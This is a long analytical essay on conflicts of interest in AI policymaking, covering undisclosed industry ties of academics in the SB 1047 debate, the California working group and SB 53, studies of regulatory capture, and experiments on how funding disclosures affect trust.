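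The statement listed only its authors' universities and research institutes. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the 17 also had company posts. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research. The other four had co-founded companies: Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (Probabl). In October 2024 the group had added a note saying that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the people or the companies, so readers could learn from it that some conflicts existed but not whose they were.

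Casper and colleagues were right that this fell short of normal practice, particularly in a political statement. But they also called the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive that they did not demonstrate. By their own count, 12 of the 17 people who signed had no such tie. The statement also asked for greater transparency from AI developers and a system for reporting harm, which would have given the companies more work. Casper and colleagues also cited the older audit carelessly. They said it showed that a "large majority" of computer science faculty had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them, but that holds only for professors with known records at four elite universities. Among all the professors in the sample, the figure was 47%.

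Their best argument is equally good whether or not all 17 academics were wholly independent. They wanted early laws that force companies to test, document and report, because companies hold much of the information about what their models can do, and a government that waits for strong evidence before acting may never get it.

In July 2025 a longer version of the call appeared in a leading scientific journal, with a proper disclosure statement. The statement named the companies of Li, Stoica and Liang but listed none for Pineau or Varoquaux, without indicating whether their ties had ended. It also listed company ties for four original signatories whom Casper and colleagues had not counted. Sanjeev Arora worked part-time for Meta, Yejin Choi consulted for Nvidia, Sanmi Koyejo had co-founded the start-up Virtue AI, and Dawn Song had founded Oasis Labs. The statement gave no starting dates, so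 some of these ties may have been new, but Casper and colleagues' count of five may well have been too low.

The academics do not seem to have published a direct reply to the criticism. The 2025 version cites *Pitfalls* on a different point, that people have sometimes misused appeals to evidence, and does not address the complaint over disclosure. But its content had moved closer to the critics' position. It recommended that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices to the public, and described laws as a way to produce evidence as well as a response to it.

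### The California working group and SB 53

After the veto, Li helped design the bill's replacement. Newsom asked her to lead a working group on frontier AI with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then headed the Carnegie Endowment and later became an Anthropic trustee and executive. An obvious objection was that the governor had rejected a safety bill and then put one of its best-known opponents in charge of advising him.

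The group's membership was broader than that: its writers included Deborah Raji, the critic of licences for powerful models, and Bengio and Toner were among the reviewers of its draft. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. They endorsed no particular bill, but proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would publish information about their safety practices and outsiders could check it. They also recommended protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

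Their position on evidence differed from that of the 2024 statement, although many of the same people were involved. They, Li among them, wrote that good policy should draw on predictions, simulations and historical cases as well as harms already observed. This addressed one of the main objections to waiting for proof.

The report's opening pages identify its contributors by their universities and think tanks but do not mention World Labs. Six weeks later, the disclosure statement in the July article listed Cuéllar as a board member of the AI company Inflection AI but did not say when he had joined. After a year of argument about undisclosed interests, a report commissioned by the governor could have disclosed such ties at the start.

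Wiener then wrote a new bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from his office, presents the bill as enacting the working group's recommendations.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Written protocol before training | Companies publish their safety practices | Large companies publish their protocols, with trade secrets removed |
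| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | A reporting system | Report critical incidents within 15 days |
| Outside checks | Annual audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | None listed in the press release |
| Shutdown | Full shutdown capability | Not among its main principles | None listed in the press release |

SB 53 clearly follows the report in relying on public disclosure. But its incident reports and its plan for a public computing cluster were already in SB 1047. Wiener's office wrote the release while Newsom was deciding whether to sign, so it had good reason to give Newsom's working group as much credit as possible. The larger change was that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI. Such liability had been Li's first objection in 2024.

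The report supported legal duties for AI companies, which an opponent of all regulation would not have done, though someone suspicious of Li's investors could say that they got the lighter law they wanted. Politicians on both sides cited Li's academic standing without mentioning World Labs. Pelosi called her a top academic in 2024 while trying to stop Wiener's bill, and Wiener's office introduced her as the "godmother of AI" and co-director of a Stanford institute in 2025 while trying to pass his next one.

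### When a tie is a reason to check a claim

A company tie matters most when people have to take a claim on trust. Li's view that the bill would make developers too cautious was a forecast, which most legislators could test only by asking other experts. Her interest in an AI company was a good reason to ask them. Her claim about the "kill switch", which Lovely called false, was about the text of a bill. Anyone could check it by reading how the bill defined a shutdown, so World Labs' investors have no bearing on whether it was true.

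A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an expert's ties to a company should count. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and an independent expert would oppose a bad bill 90% of the time and a good one 20% of the time. If that expert opposes the bill, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If an expert with a stake in an AI company would also oppose a bad bill 90% of the time, but a good one 60% of the time, that expert's opposition raises the chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. The second expert's opposition is much weaker evidence against the bill, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason to support the bill.

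By the same reasoning, statements people make against their own interests deserve more weight. Li's support for reporting duties in 2025 is more informative than her opposition to SB 1047, unless her company saw those duties as a minor burden that would help it avoid something worse.

Citing a speaker's ties is merely a personal attack when it replaces an answer to the argument. Google once dismissed a critical report on the academics it funded because Oracle, a competitor, had paid the group that wrote it. Abdalla and Abdalla noted that Google was accepting their own point, that company money affects research. But Oracle's funding did not itself make the list of Google's grants wrong, and Google could have identified any inaccurate entries. Pirate Wires had a better case against Hendrycks because it identified a specific clause from which he might profit. Reporting only that his centre took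 money from people worried about AI would have added little to what he already said openly.

Common ties also explain less about why academics disagree. If most AI professors have had some link to a technology company, that link can't explain why Bengio supported SB 1047 while others opposed it. A current ownership stake in a company that the bill might affect, or money from the bill's most active opponent, is a much more specific tie.

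Publishers can ask reviewers to check a paper for signs that a conflict of interest affected it. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), RAND gave its reviewers the authors' full disclosure statement before they read the paper. It asked them whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured results that suited people with a conflict, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. RAND ran the review itself, so outsiders still have to trust its choice of reviewers, but the process went well beyond the note that "several authors" had other affiliations.

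## Interviews, news analysis and public comments: wider studies of industry influence

Audits can count the academics who have taken company money, but they can't show whether the companies got the laws they wanted as a result. Three broader studies of industry influence on AI policy have dealt with regulatory capture, which is hard to prove. One team interviewed policy experts, another coded news articles, and a third examined the sources people cited in comments to US federal agencies about AI.

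### What counts as proof of capture

Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that repeatedly serves the regulated industry over the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They wanted a stricter definition because most people who allege capture do not rigorously try to establish a cause, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*.

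On this definition, a critic has to show that a policy helped the industry, that it harmed the public and that the industry brought it about. A rule that matches an industry's wishes is evidence only of the first of these. For several generations, researchers have found correlations between official decisions and industry wishes, but Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, says that scholars still have great difficulty demonstrating capture.

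Engstrom (2013) gave two reasons for this difficulty. Anyone alleging capture needs a view of what the public interest is, and must work out what the policy would have been without the industry's influence. Suppose an agency sides with AI companies in 60 of 100 decisions, but would have done so in 55 of them anyway because its staff already held the same view. The companies changed five decisions, and those five are capture only if they made the public worse off. Anthropic supported chip export controls, for example, but researchers at CSET had argued for such controls before the company existed.

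Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could judge the public interest by the laws Congress has passed, and ask whether special interests had moved policy away from the purpose of those laws. He also treated capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. His test works less well for AI, because much federal AI policy has come from executive orders and companies' voluntary promises. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, an article on how people use the term, notes that scholars have looked for but not found an objective way to identify capture.

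### Seventeen interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) because most information about industry influence is not public. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eight were with people at think tanks, five with academics and other researchers, two with a current and a former congressional staffer, one with an advocacy group and one with a foundation. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

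Kevin Wei, the lead author, showed interviewees a table of channels through which companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. Two colleagues then independently coded the anonymised transcripts. The results for seven of the 15 channels were as follows.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem and set priorities | 15 |
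| Advocacy | Companies lobby, meet and brief officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies share, withhold or distort information | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give to campaigns or officials | 4 |

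Academia therefore ranked third. Think tanks had no separate rank because Wei and colleagues counted a company's donation to a think tank as a form of academic capture. Interviewees said the pressures they saw in universities could also arise in think tanks, but the figure of ten does not show how many were worried about think tanks specifically.

Interviewees said that company money can steer what academics study, and that researchers without enough computing power depend on companies that have it. The former congressional staffer, who had seen lobbying at first hand, also gave the selection explanation. He or she thought that companies often support people with "ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" rather than paying people to change their minds. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever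 been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. The story suggests that company ties are common but do not stop people from criticising companies.

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing in 2025. An economist at a think tank dismissed the idea that rules would keep out new competitors, since the cost of training a leading model already does. The former staffer was more suspicious, and said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors face the same costs. Anthropic could have gained in this way from California's SB 53.

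Even so, most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warned readers against concluding that it was. Their caution was justified, because people who disagree about what regulation is for will also disagree about which rules go against the public interest. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but there was much less agreement on the rest.

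The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting is so broad that almost any argument a company makes to an official could fit it, and every interviewee had seen it on Wei's list. The ranking may also be out of date. In early 2024, one expert did not think donations were a major channel but expected them to become one, and Anthropic has since given money to a group that backs political candidates. Donations would probably rank higher in a new round of interviews.

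### A hundred news articles

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used press reports instead of interviews. Seven experts met weekly for about ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. From those discussions and earlier research, they drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", including lobbying, the revolving door, sponsorship of research, retaliation against whistleblowers and exaggerated claims about what a technology can do.

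Two members of the team read each of 100 articles separately, marking any mechanisms they found and copying out the supporting passages. Before they compared notes, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms in 44, and none of the same mechanisms in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped a mechanism if one of them still thought the evidence for it was too weak.

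Some of the early disagreements were oversights, such as a missed passage, and discussion is a reasonable way to correct those. But initial agreement was so low that the final labels depend heavily on the discussions, and a team with different views of AI companies might have chosen different labels.

The team found 249 instances. The largest group was influence over knowledge and public debate, followed by "elusion of law", which included cases where companies disregarded laws on copyright, privacy, competition or labour, or interpreted them in contentious ways. The most common argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15.

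The choice of articles strongly affected these results. The team drew 25 articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and chose this collection because its articles were about capture. The other 75 came from a search of Google News for three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, when governments were holding AI summits or negotiating the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained certain words, such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "summit", which left 683. They selected 181 of these as relevant and sampled 75.

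Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Across all 100 articles, lobbying appeared in about 12%, but that average depends on how many came from each source. With an even split and the same rates, it would have been about 21%, and neither figure measures how often AI companies lobby.

Reuters also reports fines and lawsuits, but private lobbying, such as a dinner with a senator, rarely makes the news. That probably helps explain why lawbreaking ranked so high and lobbying so low. None of the title words referred to universities or think tanks, so the search was unlikely to find many stories about them.

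A label is also far from proof of capture. One of the 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", covers officials who repeat an industry's position while dismissing or ignoring others. An official who says that regulation will slow innovation may have learned this from a lobbyist or may have believed it for 20 years, and the article often does not show which. Birhane and colleagues said they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, yet they urged policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The 249 instances cannot support that conclusion without evidence of what changed because of the companies' conduct.

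### Public comments on 40 federal proposals

When US agencies write regulations, they usually have to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. They also ask for comments before deciding whether to propose a rule. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies supply so much technical material that officials come to depend on them and other groups can't keep up. If this happened through public comments, business comments should contain more evidence than everyone else's.

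In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this on public comments about 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing those shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files they could not read as text. Most of the short comments came from individuals, so the study mainly describes organised participants.

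To find the evidence in these comments, the team converted each one to plain text and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, pick out every sentence with a citation and match it to its link, footnote or reference. They checked the model against 101 comments marked by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for citations, where 1 means it missed nothing and invented nothing. That is accurate enough to compare large groups, but not to trust the count for any single comment.

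The team then sorted the citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They classified most of them with simple rules, such as treating any address ending in ".gov" as a government source. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the web to classify many of the others, and people classified the ones it was unsure about. In a hand check of 623 of Claude's confident answers, 620 were right. The final set had 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites.

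The table compares each group with businesses, after adjusting for comment length. A figure of 2 means twice as many citations as a business comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
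| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited sources less than any other kind of organisation, the opposite of what would be expected if they were using comments for information capture. Their trade associations cited more, and cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as the businesses did. Companies may leave the formal argument to their associations, in which case the figures for businesses alone understate what the industry submits.

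Commenters of all kinds commonly cited their own organisations. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40% had an author from the same university, compared with 16% for businesses. This contradicts Tran and colleagues' statement in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research. However, 64% of the company papers that businesses cited had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 38% for universities.

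The university figure also needs careful interpretation, because a policy researcher who cites a stranger in her university's engineering department counts as citing her own organisation. This is a much weaker form of self-promotion than a company citing its own product team.

Tran and colleagues concluded there was little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control of regulators' information. That conclusion is fair, but the word "alone" is important. A company can tell an agency what a rule would cost, or how its model performed in an internal test, without citing anything. Officials may have no other source for such facts, which would make them more dependent on the company than a long list of citations would. The team also left out reports attached to comments, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

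The study also sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder. Think tanks had no separate category, and the team coded subsidiaries and programmes under their parent organisation, so a comment from CSET would normally count as Georgetown's. A think tank with a grant from OpenAI would not count as a business, nor would a professor with company funding, which earlier audits found to be common in computer science. Some company-funded evidence may therefore appear in the table as coming from independent groups.

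Tran and colleagues described civil society organisations as "honest brokers", which widen the choices open to officials, and businesses as advocates for one option. The data only weakly support these labels, because the team did not record what each comment recommended. A campaign group could cite many kinds of sources and use them all to argue for a ban.

### Which research think tanks and congressional committees cite

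Which evidence an organisation chooses matters as much as how much it cites. Furnas, LaPira and Wang studied this across US policy, not just AI. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern Study Finds Science Used Differently by Policymakers in Different Parties* (2025), they analysed congressional committee reports since 1995, hearings since 2001 and 191,118 documents from 121 ideological think tanks. They matched the citations to a database of 122 million scientific publications.

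The use of science in these documents rose about sixfold over 25 years. KRCU Public Radio (2025) reported that Democratic-led committees cited science nearly twice as often as Republican-led ones, and that left-leaning think tanks cited it five times as often as right-leaning ones. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides.

Furnas and Wang (2026) then looked more closely at the shared papers in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*. According to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*, they counted roughly 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 papers and found that both parties' sides had cited 6.7% of the papers. The overlap is low partly because the average paper had only about two citations, and a paper cited in only one document can't have citations from both sides. The difference in how often the two sides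 cite any science is harder to explain this way.

These findings suggest that a donor's influence is hard to detect from a think tank's footnotes. A free-market institute funded by an AI company may cite only studies that find regulation costly, but it might well have cited the same studies without the money.

### Where the three studies agree and differ

Arguments and framing ranked near the top in both the interviews and the news analysis. That group contains ten of Birhane and colleagues' 27 mechanisms, more than any other, so the readers had more chances to mark one, which makes the agreement less impressive. The two studies appear to conflict on lobbying, since experts named advocacy in 13 of 17 interviews and Reuters hardly mentioned it. But experts who work in policy see lobbying all the time, while a news agency reports it only when something unusual happens.

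The comment study found no sign that industry was overwhelming regulators with evidence. This fits the interviews rather well, although it might seem to contradict both other studies. Only one of Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned information overload, the closest channel to the one Tran and colleagues tested. Nine worried about companies withholding or selecting information, and a count of citations can't detect what a company left out. Many public comments also arrive after officials have begun drafting, but a think-tank executive in Europe told Wei that the most important stage may come before then, when whoever frames the problem can shape the whole law.

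Business comments may still influence regulation. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more influence on final rules than others did, although large computer-based studies have found at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what agencies adopt. An agency might pay attention to a major company's comment, even one that cites no sources, because the company could sue or because the rule won't work without its cooperation. Tran and colleagues could not test for such influence on AI rules because many of the proposals had not led to regulations.

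The studies give reason to look for industry influence in private meetings, early drafts and public argument before the comment files, but they do not show that industry has captured US AI policy. Proving that would require successive drafts and some evidence of what officials would otherwise have done, as it would for RAND's part in Biden's executive order.

### The researchers' own affiliations

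Several of these researchers work for institutions that are part of the dispute. Wei was a fellow at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, whose donors have included Open Philanthropy, and "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for the study. RAND had worked on Biden's executive order, so it was convenient for RAND that most experts in the study worried about weak regulation and few worried about rules that protect large companies.

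There is no sign that the RAND connection affected the results. Wei and colleagues sought out people with different political views, and they reported both sharp criticism of the industry and doubts about that criticism. But they found some interviewees through people they knew, and because they promised anonymity and later deleted the identifying data, nobody can check whether the sample leaned one way. Readers have to trust the researchers more than usual, so the connection is worth knowing about.

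Thirteen of the 17 interviews were with people at universities, think tanks and other research organisations. These people know more than most about how company money affects such places, but they also have a stake in what the study concludes. Wei and colleagues proposed more independent funding for universities and think tanks, among other remedies. This may be a good idea, but it would benefit their own employers and many of the people they interviewed.

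Birhane and two of the other six authors work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which openly campaigns against corporate power over AI. The lab's own summary describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. Its funders include the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative and the Luminate foundation, all disclosed in the paper. The lab's strong opinion matters here because the labels required so much judgement, though it does not make the coding wrong. A good test would be to give the same 100 articles to readers from a free-market institute and see how many of the 249 instances they also identified.

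Tran and colleagues all work at the University of Washington, and their study makes universities look well informed. They also used models made by Google and Anthropic, two companies with a stake in AI regulation. Neither tie is very worrying, because most of the comments are public and another team could repeat the count with different software.

None of the three studies measured the influence of philanthropists, which is a larger gap. Wei and colleagues studied only companies, though they acknowledged that other interests also shape policy and cited research on the AI safety community as an example. Birhane and colleagues' mechanisms describe what companies and governments do, and Tran and colleagues did not separate groups by donor. The studies therefore can't settle whether Open Philanthropy's money has affected AI policy more or less than the industry's, a question central to much of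 the argument over RAND, CSET and the Horizon fellowships.

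## Experiments: how affiliations and disclosures change what people believe

Records of jobs and grants can't separate the effect of a tie from selection. An experiment can separate them by giving randomly chosen groups the same document and changing only the author's employer or the funding statement. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their reactions must come from that change. Researchers have run such experiments with civil servants, doctors and economists, but apparently none yet on AI policy.

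### University and think-tank labels

The experiment closest to the work of think tanks took place in the provincial government of British Columbia, Canada. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) gave policy staff excerpts from university, think-tank and advocacy-group studies of the minimum wage and of income splitting, which lets couples divide their income for tax purposes. Half of the participants saw the true authors, while the other half read the same excerpts with the authors switched at random. Everyone rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all".

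Doberstein described two of the results in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* When correctly attributed, a paper by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had the lowest average rating of the minimum-wage studies. When he attributed it to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a reader giving it a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. A paper by Toronto economists did very well under their names, but the odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when he attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

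Changes in odds sound larger than changes in percentages. Suppose that 20% of readers would call a paper at least somewhat credible under a think tank's name. The odds are then 1 to 4, and quadrupling them gives 1 to 1, or 50% of readers. If 80% would accept a paper under a university's name, a 68% fall in the odds would leave about 56%. These are still big effects for a change of name, although Doberstein probably picked striking examples for a general audience.

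The pattern also held in a larger sample. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reported that 701 policy analysts in four provincial governments gave academic work a "credibility bonus" and think-tank and advocacy work a "credibility penalty", regardless of its content. Ordinary citizens seem to make a similar distinction. In early 2025, a survey experiment with 2,546 Finns randomly varied the source of a policy report. Participants rated its accuracy about 8 points higher out of 100 when it came from university researchers than when it came from the government, while a think tank's name made no clear difference.

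Doberstein found some comfort in officials' suspicion of institutes whose conclusions always match their ideology, but complained in *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016) that many officials were "in essence giving academics a free pass". The suspicion is partly reasonable, since someone reading an excerpt cannot see what evidence the author left out. But trusting academics so readily is a problem in AI policy, where many professors also have company ties. An official who reads less critically after seeing "Stanford" or "Carnegie Mellon" may not notice that the professor also runs a start-up. CSET is a think tank at Georgetown, so officials might trust it more if they notice the university's name, or less if they notice that it is a think tank.

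### Company funding and drug trials

In 2012 the physician and lawyer Aaron Kesselheim and eight co-authors published an experiment on how doctors respond to company funding of drug trials. They wrote 27 summaries of imaginary trials of three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. For each drug they varied the quality of the trial (high, medium or low) and the funding statement, which named a drug company, named the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or was missing. Each doctor read three summaries, one for each drug, covering all three levels of quality and all three kinds of funding statement.

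Of the 503 doctors invited, 269 took part. Science-Based Medicine, a blog that quotes the paper at length, reports that the doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. They also marked down company-funded trials at every level of quality. Naming a company as the funder, rather than giving no funding statement, cut the odds that a doctor would see the trial as highly rigorous by 37% and the odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug by 32%. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company-funded trial as one from an NIH-funded trial.

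Kesselheim and his co-authors worried that doctors would ignore good evidence. Their concern is fair, because a large, well-run trial leaves a sponsor less room to bias the result. But The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a summary can't show whether a company buried an unfavourable trial or hired a ghostwriter. If companies do these things more often than public funders, it is rational to trust industry-funded trials somewhat less, though nobody knows how much less. The same article notes that three of the study's nine authors had disclosed payments from drug companies or their trade association, and sensibly doesn't hold this against them.

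The experiment had two weaknesses. The company statement also said that the lead author had financial ties to the company, so the doctors may have been reacting to those ties more than to the funding. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), participants also knew that the trials were imaginary and that the study was about funding disclosures, which would encourage them to look sceptical.

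Other experiments with doctors found much smaller effects. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, tested such statements on French general practitioners and found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that Dutch psychiatrists gave an average credibility rating of 4.64 with an industry funding statement and 4.76 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whoever had funded the trial, the psychiatrists trusted it more when the treatment failed than when it worked, and they may have seen a positive result as a reason for suspicion.

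### Which ties people discount most

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, compared many kinds of tie in one survey. They described economics and science findings to economists and to a representative sample of Americans, randomly varied the author's conflict of interest, and asked respondents how much it changed their trust. Conflicts lowered trust in economics papers by 30% on average, and by 25% even among the most eminent economists.

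| The author's tie | Fall in trust |
|---|---|
| Data from a company that can review the results | 52% |
| $1 million consulting fee | 44% |
| Seeking a job with an organisation that benefits from the findings | 42% |
| $10,000 consulting fee | 37% |
| Appointment by such an organisation two years after publication | 30% |
| Past work as an expert witness for a private plaintiff | 28% |
| Political views | 17% |
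| Past work as an expert witness for the US Justice Department | 15% |

A fee a hundred times larger lowered trust by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues took this to mean that people expect unconscious bias more than bribery, since a larger bribe should work better. If so, the small size of OpenAI's think-tank grants would not reassure everyone. The results on jobs are consistent with the case for cooling-off periods, but most of the distrust remained even after two years.

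Experts were less troubled by conflicts of interest in their own field. Economists who study competition law were less troubled than finance specialists by a paper from a paid expert witness in a competition case, but more troubled than them by a consultant's paper on a trading strategy. AI researchers who review each other's disclosures may be similarly lenient. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers on technology companies whose authors acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests. They guessed that the authors thought such ties were irrelevant.

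These percentages measure suspicion, which could be too high or too low, so Barrios and colleagues also reviewed studies of actual bias in medicine. In observational studies, where researchers only watch what happens to patients, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times as high with company sponsorship as without it. In randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the drug, they were 1.3 times as high. Most AI policy papers rest on forecasts, case studies and judgement, which lack a randomised trial's protection against bias. That is a reason to worry about authors with a stake in the findings, though the medical figures can't be used to estimate the size of the bias in AI policy.

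### The coin-jar experiment

The work above concerns readers, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied how disclosure affects the person who discloses, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full procedure and results.

In the experiment, the team randomly assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar of coins closely. They knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator, who then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote an estimate.

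Estimators always earned more for accuracy. An estimate within 50 cents of the true value was worth $5, and the payment fell in steps to nothing once the error passed $5. The advisers' pay depended on their group:

- With no conflict, advisers earned money on the same scale as estimators, and the estimators knew it.
- With a hidden conflict, advisers earned more the further the estimate went above the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimators did not know.
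- With a disclosed conflict, advisers had the same incentive to push estimates up, but a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator about it.

Advisers also privately recorded their best guess, with a bonus for accuracy, so the team could measure how much each exaggerated. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
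| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values averaging $3.32 above their private guesses when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 above when estimators knew about it. Knowing about the conflict led estimators to discount the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but this was not enough to offset the $4 rise in the suggestions.

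Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which they feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both.

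The results are more mixed than summaries usually suggest. The increase in estimators' errors was statistically significant, but their loss of pay just missed the usual threshold for significance, and their extra wariness could have been chance. The average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice happened to push the average towards the true value even as individual estimates became more scattered. An estimator who sensibly discounted that advice could end up further from the correct answer.

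Cain acknowledged this problem, and the team ran a second study with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested an average of about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with a hidden one and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to improve their estimates, but Cain reported effects on pay similar to those in the first study.

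People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the source wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others got a vague warning that the source "may have been trying" to sway them. No version of the warning made a significant difference. The vague warning resembles the 2024 note in which "several authors" of a statement on AI policy admitted to unlisted affiliations.

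Disclosure does not backfire in every experiment. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledged that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments, but argued that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain is defending his earlier work, but the point is good because few conflicted experts think of themselves as liars.

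Laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors have had mixed effects too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research linking a Massachusetts disclosure law to fewer prescriptions for several kinds of branded and generic drugs. After a 2012 federal law, average payments hardly changed, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure is by far the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found it in virtually every policy they considered in *The Limits of Transparency*. It may be popular more because it costs little and lets everyone keep their posts and investments than because of its results.

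| Remedy | Evidence from the experiments | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers may discount too little, too much or not at all, and advisers may exaggerate more | The interest and the person's influence |
| Recusal | None of these experiments tested it | The interest, and colleagues' loyalty to the absent person |
| Divestment | Coin-jar advisers without a conflict barely exaggerated | Duties to an employer, friendships and beliefs |

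The coin-jar results are a poor argument for secrecy, though they are sometimes used to argue against disclosure. People can't correct for a conflict of interest they don't know about, or seek a second opinion because of it. Disclosure also lets journalists and opponents check an adviser's work, which no one in the experiment could do. It should be the minimum for anyone who writes a public paper on an AI bill, but many institutes don't do even this much. Only 35% of the North American think tanks that answered a survey disclose their funders, compared with 67% in Asia, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025).

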